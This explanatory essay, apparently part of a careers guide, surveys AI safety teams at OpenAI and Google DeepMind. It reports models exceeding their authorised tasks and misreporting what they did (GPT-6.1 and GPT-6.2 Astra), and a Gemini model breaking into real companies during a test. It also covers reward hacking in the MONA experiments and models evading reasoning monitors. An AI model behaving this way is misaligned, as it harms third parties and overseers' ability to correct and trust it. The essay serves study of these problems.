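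To measure monitorability, OpenAI's staff give a model a task and ask a second model, the monitor, about what the first one did. For example, they add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. The monitor's score is its success rate on cases where the behavior occurred multiplied by its success rate on cases where it didn't. A monitor that is right about 80% of the first group and 90% of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every case is wrong about the whole second group, so it scores zero.

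### The decline in Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Monitors did worse with Astra than with Sol when they saw only the model's reasoning, or both its reasoning and its actions. They did better when they saw only its actions, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint.

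The decline was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When it reasoned at length, most of the gap disappeared. In a few tests, though, a hint still changed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a different, plausible explanation.

Astra was also much better at controlling its own reasoning. Staff tested this by telling models how to write their reasoning, for example using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor.

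When staff told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, including in sabotage tests. A sensitive monitor that saw everything still caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing any reasoning. But the range of such tasks had grown a lot. Tests by the UK institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have increased about tenfold.

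OpenAI had not established why Astra controls its reasoning better. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that design changes were not the cause. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and it rose along with the model's ability to work without written reasoning. If ordinary gains in capability are responsible, avoiding bad training practices won't be enough to preserve monitorability.

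Astra's design was already contentious. On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he also worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI's statement about the cause concerns only Astra's control over its reasoning, so it does not deny that Astra's design had changed.

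OpenAI planned to look for ways to reverse the decline and to develop alternatives, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is one possible tool for such monitoring. OpenAI also promised not to accept further deterioration "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it found new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

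On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, gave a somewhat harsher account. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the newspaper reported that GPT-6.1 showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous model. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

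Jain attributed part of the difficulty to a trade-off with laziness, on which GPT-6.1 had improved. If a user asks a model to repair a program and it can't open a necessary file, a lazy model gives up, an overeager one finds another way into the file, and a good one explains the problem and asks for access. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks can encourage it to get past both the technical obstacles it should overcome and the limits it should respect.

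The two faults are worse together. If a model exceeds its authority but accurately reports what it did, the user can undo the damage and change the instructions. If it also omits the action from its report, the user may not know that anything needs correcting.

OpenAI kept the model from the public, but ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reported that the company did not say whether internal testing would continue. Jain said that models must be safe inside the company too, but that the bar for release to users is extremely high. That position would allow internal use of a model that fails the public standard.

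*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The wording of the announcement supports this argument, because outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" how far short the model fell or where OpenAI had set the bar, so they can't check whether a later model cleared it.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on the same points

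OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings from its system card. On most alignment tests, particularly those that involve agents, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is similar to one of the faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. These findings compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the cancelled GPT-6.1, so they do not show how much of the problem OpenAI had fixed.

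The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz concluded that such monitoring has little value where it matters most, or soon will, and that OpenAI seemed to have no plan to fix this. The second criticism goes too far, since OpenAI had listed several lines of research in September, although it doubted they would be enough. His worry about test awareness is stronger, because when a model recognises tests more often, an equal score is weaker evidence that it is equally aligned.

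These weaknesses matter more in GPT-6.2 because it was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the system card, OpenAI considers how such a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on. It could alter the code for an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data, or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. A model might leave out a known obstacle without intending sabotage, but a researcher who relies on its report could make the same wrong decision either way. Before release, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and contained its training and tests more securely.

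### Safety inside the research organisation

The July 2026 merger put safety and research under Mia Glaese. The argument for it is that alignment staff can influence a model while researchers are still building it. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout training, from the selection of pre-training data to the grading of reinforcement learning. A separate team that received a finished model could test it and recommend safeguards but could not easily make those changes. Monitorability supports the argument even more strongly, because it may depend on a design choice that is very expensive to reverse after training.

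The argument against putting safety staff inside a research organisation is that such an organisation exists largely to make models more capable. If a monitorable design is slower, the same executive is responsible for both the safety concern and the research that would be slowed. She may settle the conflict before the Safety Advisory Group or the board hears of it. Independent safety staff could at least raise their objection with someone who does not run the research.

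The dispute about more opaque designs gives some support to both views. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, shared a proposal against such designs in a Slack channel that included Pachocki. He later helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. He could reach the right people early, as supporters of integration would expect, but this access gave him no power over the decision.

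A disagreement about outside access shows the conflict of interest more clearly. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, worried that METR would not see enough. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. Protecting valuable designs is reasonable, but it is awkward that the head of safety and research must weigh it against an investigation of the company's own models.

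Superalignment's history gives reason to doubt that a separate team would be stronger. The team had its own name, a public promise of computing power and the chief scientist, Sutskever, as one of its leaders, yet it reportedly could not get the processors it needed. A team has little independence if it must ask for resources from the people it may have to oppose. Superalignment's history doesn't support integration either, since Sutskever's senior position in research did not solve the problem.

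The GPT-6.1 decision is the best evidence so far that safety staff can prevail under the new structure, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch less than three months after the merger. But its agents' misbehaviour was then in the news almost every week, and releasing another unreliable model would have been unusually damaging. The release of GPT-6.2 is more worrying, because OpenAI had already found that the model could evade some monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra, which had prompted the promise of a limit. If OpenAI published that limit and the test behind it, alignment staff could hold research leaders to it despite reporting to them.

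## AGI safety work at Google DeepMind

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind does alignment research and much of the work that OpenAI calls preparedness. A safety policy that the team drafts for Google can affect products with billions of users, but many more people have to approve it than at a smaller company.

Rohin Shah wrote Google DeepMind's hiring post for the team in early 2025. He named himself, Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as leaders, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. Google DeepMind's 2026 post lists only Shah as leader. Neither post gives a headcount, though Shah called the team small relative to Google and thought Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger.

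In 2025 the team consisted of AGI Alignment, which studied how to supervise and understand advanced models, and Frontier Safety, which developed and applied the company's safety framework. Researchers mostly chose their own projects, though Frontier Safety assigned more of its tasks. Those who chose their own had to find collaborators and convince Shah that the work could plausibly reduce risk.

Shah preferred "roofshots" to attempts at a breakthrough. He used the term for fairly obvious work that mainly needs good execution. He also favoured projects that Google would eventually use, or that needed something only a frontier developer has. He often steered other ideas towards outside collaborators. About ten team members had supervised some 50 external researchers over the previous year, and those researchers had produced about 25 papers.

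By July 2026 the team had more specialised groups. A Google job advert, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), describes work in roughly these areas.

| Area | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Deep alignment | Find and fix sources of misalignment in future Gemini models, and look for training methods whose effects carry over better to new situations |
| Simulation and interpretability | Simulate future risks now, and study a model's internal computation to explain odd behaviour or detect that it recognises a test |
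| Agent control | Build protections against the company's own AI agents, in case some are misaligned |
| Amplified oversight | Develop ways to supervise models that outperform people, such as debate, and preserve and measure monitorability |
| Stress testing | Look for ways in which a particular model might be imperfectly aligned |
| Frontier Safety | Advise executives on risk under the safety framework, using threat models and evaluations |

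The team added deep alignment and stress testing as research areas because models had become more capable. It expects to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice, and its control measures to become "load-bearing for safety in the near future". Somebody has to keep a monitor running if the company relies on it, so the team has less freedom than it used to have to hire excellent people and then build projects around them.

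Control research is also changing direction. Most of it has focused on models' written reasoning, and the team thinks it has done much of the easy work there. The team now plans to prepare for models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which publishes the company's thinking on AGI, Shah and Dragan argue that developers must strive to keep this reasoning readable. The two positions are compatible, and it would be imprudent to plan only for success in keeping reasoning readable, since OpenAI found a decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

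### How the team sees its own approach

In the 2026 post, the team says it believes it puts more emphasis than its counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic on the technical groundwork for regulation. A test that a regulator can use has to work at different companies, produce results that outsiders understand, and be hard to game. The team's examples of this work include an early suite of dangerous-capability evaluations, a method for measuring AI progress over several years that the research organisation Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, and a metric that can identify models designed to reason internally instead of in text. Such a metric might have helped settle the argument over Astra's design if OpenAI had let someone apply it.

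The team also prefers producing knowledge to advocacy. It regards many disputes about AI safety as disagreements about facts or as problems of execution. While other researchers have built demonstrations in which training on a model's written reasoning goes wrong, Shah's team studied when such training is risky. This is more useful to an engineer deciding whether a particular training run is acceptable, though a vivid demonstration may do more to persuade an executive that there is a problem.

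A third difference is that the team focuses on systems much more capable than current ones. It usually has in mind AI with roughly human intelligence that speeds up progress through other advantages, such as working faster, rather than superintelligence. In the interview transcript *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah puts the planning horizon between three months and five years, depending on the project.

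The team also writes long roadmaps for AGI safety and AI control to try to fit its projects into one plan. A common plan makes gaps easier to spot. For example, a monitor might depend on readable reasoning when nobody is working on what to do if the reasoning can't be read.

These comparisons come from a recruitment post and rest on the team's impression of its rivals. The differences are probably ones of emphasis, since Anthropic also recruits people to work on debate and stress testing. The team admits that its focus on future systems has probably made it late to useful work on present ones, including research inspired by the persona selection model, the idea that training selects among characters a language model has learned to imitate.

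Such work is hard to time. The 2026 post gives honeypot evaluations as an example of research that would matter little for current systems but might matter for somewhat stronger ones. By September 2026 OpenAI was using a honeypot test to help decide whether Astra was safe to release. The team was right to prepare the method early, but the systems it had in mind may have arrived sooner than expected.

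### MONA

MONA is a training method for a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning that gets worse as models learn to plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards, so a model can learn that a strange first step leads to a high score at the tenth step, even if no human supervisor understands why. If the plan involves deceiving the grader, training reinforces the deception too.

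Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed to remove that delayed credit. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary training, the value that software tries to increase for the action at step *t* is

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA uses only

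r(t) + a(t),

where *a* is an overseer's rating of how good the action looks as part of a longer plan. The overseer gives this rating without seeing how the plan turns out. The overseer looks ahead, but the model learns only from the immediate reward and the rating.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed the tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests that even an incorrect program could pass. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depended on whether the overseer considered them good, not on whether the program later passed them, so the model had no reason to make them easy.

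Another experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the session when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others for extra reward. The agent trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, because blocking the camera earned no reward by itself and the overseer had no reason to approve of it. MONA's main advantage is that it works without anyone having to detect the cheating.

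MONA can also prevent a model from learning good plans. If an unusual first step would lead to a better medicine but the overseer can't see its value, the model isn't rewarded for taking it. A company that wants the strongest possible results therefore has a reason not to use MONA. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and a poor overseer can approve a bad action. MONA is most attractive where an undetected plan would be more dangerous than a somewhat less inventive model.

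### The dangerous-capability evaluations

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison, Catt and colleagues (2024) tried out the team's suite on the Gemini 1.0 models, covering persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to get money or computers and run copies of itself without human help. Self-reasoning is its ability to think about its own situation and change the software around it.

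In the persuasion tests, paid participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to click on a suspicious link or give money to charity, and researchers recorded how often it succeeded. In the cybersecurity tests, the model used ordinary computer tools to attack practice systems.

Self-proliferation was harder to score. A typical task, such as installing a language model on a new server, takes many steps, and the early Gemini models almost always failed at one of them. The pass rate would have been close to zero for every model and given no warning of progress. The researchers therefore divided each task into milestones and measured how much help the model needed to get past them.

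At a difficult point, the model proposed several next actions and a human expert chose the best. Choosing one of eight proposals supplies at most three bits of information (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A model that needs 30 bits of help to finish a task is further from doing it alone than one that needs three, even though both fail without help. An evaluator can track this figure across models and, if it falls, warn of the danger before any model succeeds alone.

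Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.0, but they found rudimentary abilities in all four areas. The results are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable, but Google DeepMind still uses this approach of testing capabilities for early warnings. Its later work on stealth and self-reasoning addresses whether a model could deceive its developers.

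### The Frontier Safety Framework and its engineers

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Shah claimed in 2025 that an update had made the framework the first of its kind to address deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

Staff also set an alert threshold below each critical level, which gives them time to study a model and prepare safeguards before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches a critical level, they have to write a safety case.

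Under the 2025 versions, a corporate governance body had to find that safety case adequate before Google could make the model generally available. The February 2025 text listed two councils at Google DeepMind and one at Google as examples of such bodies. The AGI safety team advises executives but doesn't make the decision. OpenAI gives the final decision to its leadership and Anthropic gives it to two named officers, so it is easier to tell who would be responsible for a bad decision at either company than at Google.

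Engineers on Frontier Safety's Risk Assessment team produce much of the evidence. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* advertises two such posts in London. The engineers look for new ways a model could cause catastrophe, build tests for them, and measure the risk again with safeguards in place. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control.

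Google DeepMind wants its safety staff to spend their time and computing power on the most informative measurements. Suppose an engineer has one week before a review. Another biology quiz that the model will almost certainly pass would change nobody's mind. It would be more useful to test whether the biology filter still works when someone splits a request across several conversations, because the result might lead the company to delay the release.

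The advert asks for extensive research experience with deep learning and strong Python programming. As in OpenAI's equivalent job, a general ability to assess future risks matters more than specialist knowledge of weapons or hacking. Among specialisms, Google DeepMind most values expertise in automated AI research and loss of control. Outside experts who already know what to measure are probably hardest to find in these areas, because no model has yet caused either catastrophe.

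In addition to capability scores, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers safeguards for the released model, monitoring after launch, control of AI agents, and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. For weapons, it includes threat models, assessments against the critical levels and a further set of levels, and independent external testing. It also examines whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed in them.

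In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical capability levels but had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, which is set below the critical level. Google could therefore release the model without the full response required at a critical level, although the model's hacking ability needed closer study. Most of the tests are not public, so readers have to trust Google's judgement about the distance between the two thresholds.

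### The Gemini test incident

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI security. In the test, models try to retrieve information from fictional companies. According to Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Gemini had internet access by mistake, and at least one fictional company had the same name as a real one.

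Gemini guessed a password to get into one system and entered the other two with login details it found in public online records. According to Google, the model mistook these sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases without doing harm. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

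The public learned of this only in September, when Google confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular had told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July. Google said it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google had notified the authorities.

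Google's claim about its checks holds, at most, for Gemini's decision to stop, because by then the isolation had already failed and the model was inside systems that belonged to other people. Google has a stronger case for not calling this misalignment, since a model that misunderstands the limits of a test is less worrying than one that knows them and carries on. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude carried on in a similar case after realising that the companies were real.

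But the distinction is a reason to publish the details, because outsiders need them to judge what the model believed and when it stopped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents linked to Irregular's tests. Google's silence is especially awkward for a safety team that wants to lay the groundwork for regulation, since regulators would want to know about such incidents.

### Applicants' doubts, and what happened later

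In the 2025 post, Shah answered several common doubts about joining, starting with whether Google DeepMind takes AGI safety seriously. He pointed out that the founders were interested in the subject in 2010, when it was bad for a researcher's reputation, and that the company had supported a safety team since 2016. He also argued that the Frontier Safety Framework could not have got through so many parts of Google if the people there had not cared. He conceded that some of them did not take AGI safety seriously, and that more urgent business could take priority over it.

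The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring supports the concession. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported in April that Google had released the model without its safety documentation, despite having promised to publish information about its models' capabilities and risks. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made at an international summit in 2024. Google may well have run the tests on time, but it evidently cared more about releasing the model than about publishing the results.

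The argument from the founders has also weakened. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported mixed reactions among employees to a leadership reshuffle that August. Some wondered whether the new role of chairman would eventually lead Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, to leave Google. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs that month. That team is separate from Shah's, but critics feared it would lose access and independence.

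Shah said that none of the team's projects was short of computing power, which had been a problem for OpenAI's Superalignment team. He thought a given percentage increase in staff would be worth about ten times as much as the same increase in computing power. Yet Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in his summary of an interview recorded in December 2025. If people were the main shortage, slow hiring limited the team more than a lack of computing power would have.

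Shah admitted that Google's computing infrastructure slowed simple experiments, but said it also made very large ones possible. He thought outsiders exaggerated the bureaucracy. He said people could work on something else during the delays it caused, and when someone blocked an important project for a silly reason, the team took the matter to more senior staff. He judged the team's output per person to be similar to or better than that of other AI companies, based on a rough count of papers that he called "a very dumb baseline".

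Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety, unsuccessfully appealed to senior staff against a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he fought the deal from inside the company. He took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposed a framework that he says was never evaluated. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, about 600 employees signed a petition against classified military work in April, and Turner resigned in June. Appealing to senior staff can unblock a research project, but it may have little effect on a contract that senior management wants.

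An agreement with Google lets the Pentagon use the company's models for "any lawful government purpose", with restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, said that Google seemed to have no veto over particular uses and little ability to see what the Pentagon did with the models. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* quotes Google's reply that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles.

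Google describes monitoring after launch as one of the protections for Gemini 4 Argon. If Kirsch is right, monitoring can't do much on a classified network that the company can't see, and the safety team would need a separate argument for why the model is safe there.

Shah had also told applicants that anyone on the team could raise an objection and that colleagues would listen. In November a dispute arose over what staff may say outside the company. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), drawing on the *Washington Post*, reports that some British contracts at Google DeepMind forbid staff from criticizing the company and that the ban continues indefinitely after they leave. Two current employees said this made it harder to tell the public about possible consequences of AI.

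Google says it doesn't enforce such restrictions against former employees and has removed the extended ban from contracts for new employees. Staff want it to change older contracts too. Until it does, safety researchers who joined years ago may still be under a written ban.

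## How safety jobs differ from capabilities jobs, and where they overlap

Safety and capabilities staff at a frontier developer often use the same models, chips and programming tools, and many have the same job title. They differ mainly in the question they work on. A capabilities researcher asks how to make the model do more, such as finish longer programming tasks. A safety researcher asks what unintended things the model might do, such as deleting the tests its program can't pass, and how the company would notice.

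Success is easier to recognise in capabilities work than in safety work. If a new training method raises a model's success rate from 40% to 50%, the researcher knows it worked. When a monitor raises no alarm for a month, a safety researcher can't tell whether the model behaved well or the monitor missed something. Safety staff can plant faults to test the monitor, but this mostly shows whether it catches the faults they thought of.

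The skills overlap most in research and engineering, because safety and capabilities staff both train models, run large experiments and find out why results look wrong. Preparedness staff also need to think like attackers. A capabilities engineer could probably move into alignment research fairly quickly, but a program manager for responsible scaling would struggle to join a team that trains models.

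Neither safety staff nor capabilities staff decide whether to release a model. Capabilities staff have less need of a veto, since they usually want the launch, as the company does. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine AI companies with the help of seven outside experts. The institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also found that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

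Safety staff can usually publish more than capabilities staff. AI companies rarely explain in detail how they train their best models or on what data, because a competitor could copy them. But OpenAI told the institute that it had sped up its sharing of unfinished safety research and was releasing its monitorability tests for others to use. Safety staff must also keep some things secret. An exact account of how someone got past a biology filter would help the next attacker, and a paper on why a new model is hard to monitor might reveal the model's design.

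### Two research jobs at OpenAI

OpenAI's advert for a researcher in recursive self-improvement safety has a fairly close counterpart in capabilities work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines leading AI companies' open roles in early March and reports that OpenAI was hiring researchers for a Synthetic RL team, which develops reinforcement learning methods that use self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback. In self-play, a model practises against copies of itself. A simulator imitates the setting the model will work in, and synthetic feedback comes from software or another model instead of a person.

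The left column below follows OpenAI's advert for a safety job. Denain and Hutcheson describe the capabilities job only briefly, so the right column is largely inferred from what such methods involve.

| Safety researcher | Synthetic RL researcher |
|---|---|
| Develop oversight that still works when models surpass people | Develop feedback for more tasks than people could ever grade |
| Search real usage for the worst misbehaviour | Create simulated situations in which the model can practise |
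| Check that tests for reward hacking, sandbagging and scheming can be trusted | Stop the model from exploiting flaws in the simulator or grader, which would waste the training |
| Train some models to misbehave, in order to study them | Train models to succeed |
| Find out whether safety-relevant abilities lag behind dangerous ones, and train the model to improve them | Train the model to improve its abilities in general |
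| Track how much of the technical staff's work models can do | No direct counterpart, though better training increases that share |
| Prototype ways to verify compliance with AI safety agreements | No counterpart |
| Look for gaps in the company's safety cases | No counterpart |
| Persuade colleagues to adopt a safeguard | Show that a new method raises scores |

Safety and capabilities jobs are similar wherever they involve training models or building automatic graders. Someone good at stopping a model from cheating its grader would be valuable on either kind of team. The fifth line is the most ambiguous, because training a model to find flaws in other models' code, so that it can serve as a monitor, also gives the company a model that is better at programming.

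The jobs differ most when the safety researcher produces something the company doesn't need in order to sell its products, such as a way to verify an agreement between developers. In daily work, the biggest difference may be how much the researcher has to persuade colleagues. They can see why they should adopt a method that raises scores, but someone has to argue for a monitor that interrupts their work.

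### How many people work on safety

The three companies don't seem to publish the number of their safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. OpenAI and Anthropic named teams but gave no numbers, and the published answers to that question include none from Google DeepMind. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+".

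The best recent estimate of safety staffing comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson's March 2026 column in Mint, reports that the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. That was at most about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Olson gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119.

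Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It defined safety broadly to include alignment with human values, security, and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, who may not be employees. But it could easily have missed a member of technical staff who doesn't describe their work online.

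OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. This may be true, but it makes the claim hard to check, because a company that counts everyone who sometimes thinks about safety can report almost any share.

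A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 30 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These figures are partly estimates based on the companies' research agendas and publications, so they could easily miss people who do unpublished work or divide their time. The OpenAI figure looks too low for 2026, since the company listed eight safety subteams and projects in its answer to the institute.

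Even a company's employees may not know how its research is divided between safety and capabilities. In the discussion below Rohin Shah's 2025 hiring post for Google DeepMind, one person replied that the company did more capabilities research than AGI safety research, but that the ratio wasn't easy to find out.

The share of all employees who work on safety is also a poor measure of the balance between safety and capabilities, because most employees work on neither. Denain and Hutcheson found that research of every kind made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%. Open roles aren't the same as current staff, and one advert can lead to ten hires or none. Critics will tend to quote safety's share of all employees, while companies will tend to quote its share of research staff, which is higher. If a company has 1,000 employees,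 including 150 researchers, and 34 of those researchers work on safety, then safety makes up 3.4% of the workforce and 23% of the research staff.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counted publications instead. It used a Gemini model to judge from each title whether a publication concerned safety, capabilities or something else, and estimated how safety's share changed over time at each company. This method is easy to repeat, but titles can mislead, and a company that publishes its safety research while keeping its training methods secret will look more devoted to safety than it is. The companies' figures also aren't fully comparable, because some come from a paper index and others from the front page of a company blog, which contain different things. The analysis treats Google DeepMind's share as a better guide to how researchers spend their time than the other companies'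 shares.

### How much computing power goes to safety

There is even less evidence about safety's share of computing power, and no current figure seems to be public for any of the three companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to run models for users and half for research and training, where alignment experiments have to compete with the training of new models.

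If the 2023 estimate is close to what OpenAI had secured when it pledged 20% to Superalignment, the pledge came to about 21,000 H100s, or 1.2% of the company's capacity two years later.

An official figure would depend heavily on what the company counted as safety spending. OpenAI could reasonably include its new monitoring of agents, although none of the computing power used for that goes to research. It could also include the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or leave it out as a normal part of making a product. An outsider would need separate figures for research, testing, training and monitoring to learn much from the total.

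### How safety work can advance capabilities

80,000 Hours thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies speed up progress towards very powerful AI, and that some alignment research does too. One reason is that a better-behaved model is more useful. For example, OpenAI works on helping models remember their instructions through a long session, which customers who leave an agent to work overnight also want.

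When a safety evaluation lists the weaknesses that keep a model from being dangerous, the list can also help capabilities staff decide what to train next. In July, the weaknesses that kept Anthropic's models below the threshold for novel biological weapons included a tendency to overcomplicate tasks, which any scientist using Claude for harmless research would also want fixed. Anthropic could withhold such findings from the people who train its models, but those people need to know about dangers in order to remove them.

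Tools and insights also spread between teams. Denain and Hutcheson report that Anthropic was hiring for a team called Universes, which builds extremely realistic settings for training agents on long tasks. Alignment researchers also want realistic settings, so that models are less likely to recognise a test. If either team builds a convincing imitation of an office network, the other has good reason to use it. Other companies, which may take less care, can also benefit if the work is published.

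Most spillovers from safety work into capabilities come after pre-training. In 2024, 80,000 Hours argued that work at this stage, such as fine-tuning, generally contributes less to acceleration than training larger models on more data. That argument is weaker now because developers do very large reinforcement learning runs after pre-training, and a better grader or training environment can make a model much more capable. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that better products attract investment, which funds further research, and this indirect effect still applies.

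### The example of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of alignment research that also advanced capabilities. It addresses the problem that people can often recognise a helpful and honest answer but can't write a formula for one.

People first compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the standard version the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

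1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves too far from its original behaviour, since otherwise it may produce strange text that scores highly but no one would like.

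Before this training, a language model asked how to repair a bicycle might continue with five more questions about bicycles, because a web page could plausibly contain such a list. Afterwards it is much more likely to explain the repair. OpenAI used the technique to train the first version of ChatGPT.

Critics of RLHF complain that alignment researchers solved a problem that was holding back sales, which gave the companies a reason to build larger models sooner. A model that answers questions can be sold, and a successful product brings in customers, investors and competitors. 80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF has "arguably sped up the field in general" and so left less time to deal with the risks.

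Others reply that safety gained more than it lost. RLHF has helped developers control their models and gave them a practical way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research lowers risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, though it says that which research has done so is very controversial.

Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can rerun the past few years without RLHF. But companies that wanted to sell chatbots would have needed some way to make models follow instructions, and they had plenty of money to look for one. Alignment researchers therefore probably brought the technique forward by a few years at most. If so, they deserve less blame for speeding up AI development than critics suggest, and less credit for making models easier to control.

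RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery or of a convincing mistake. This weakness matters more as models improve, and much of the later work on scalable oversight is an attempt to deal with it.

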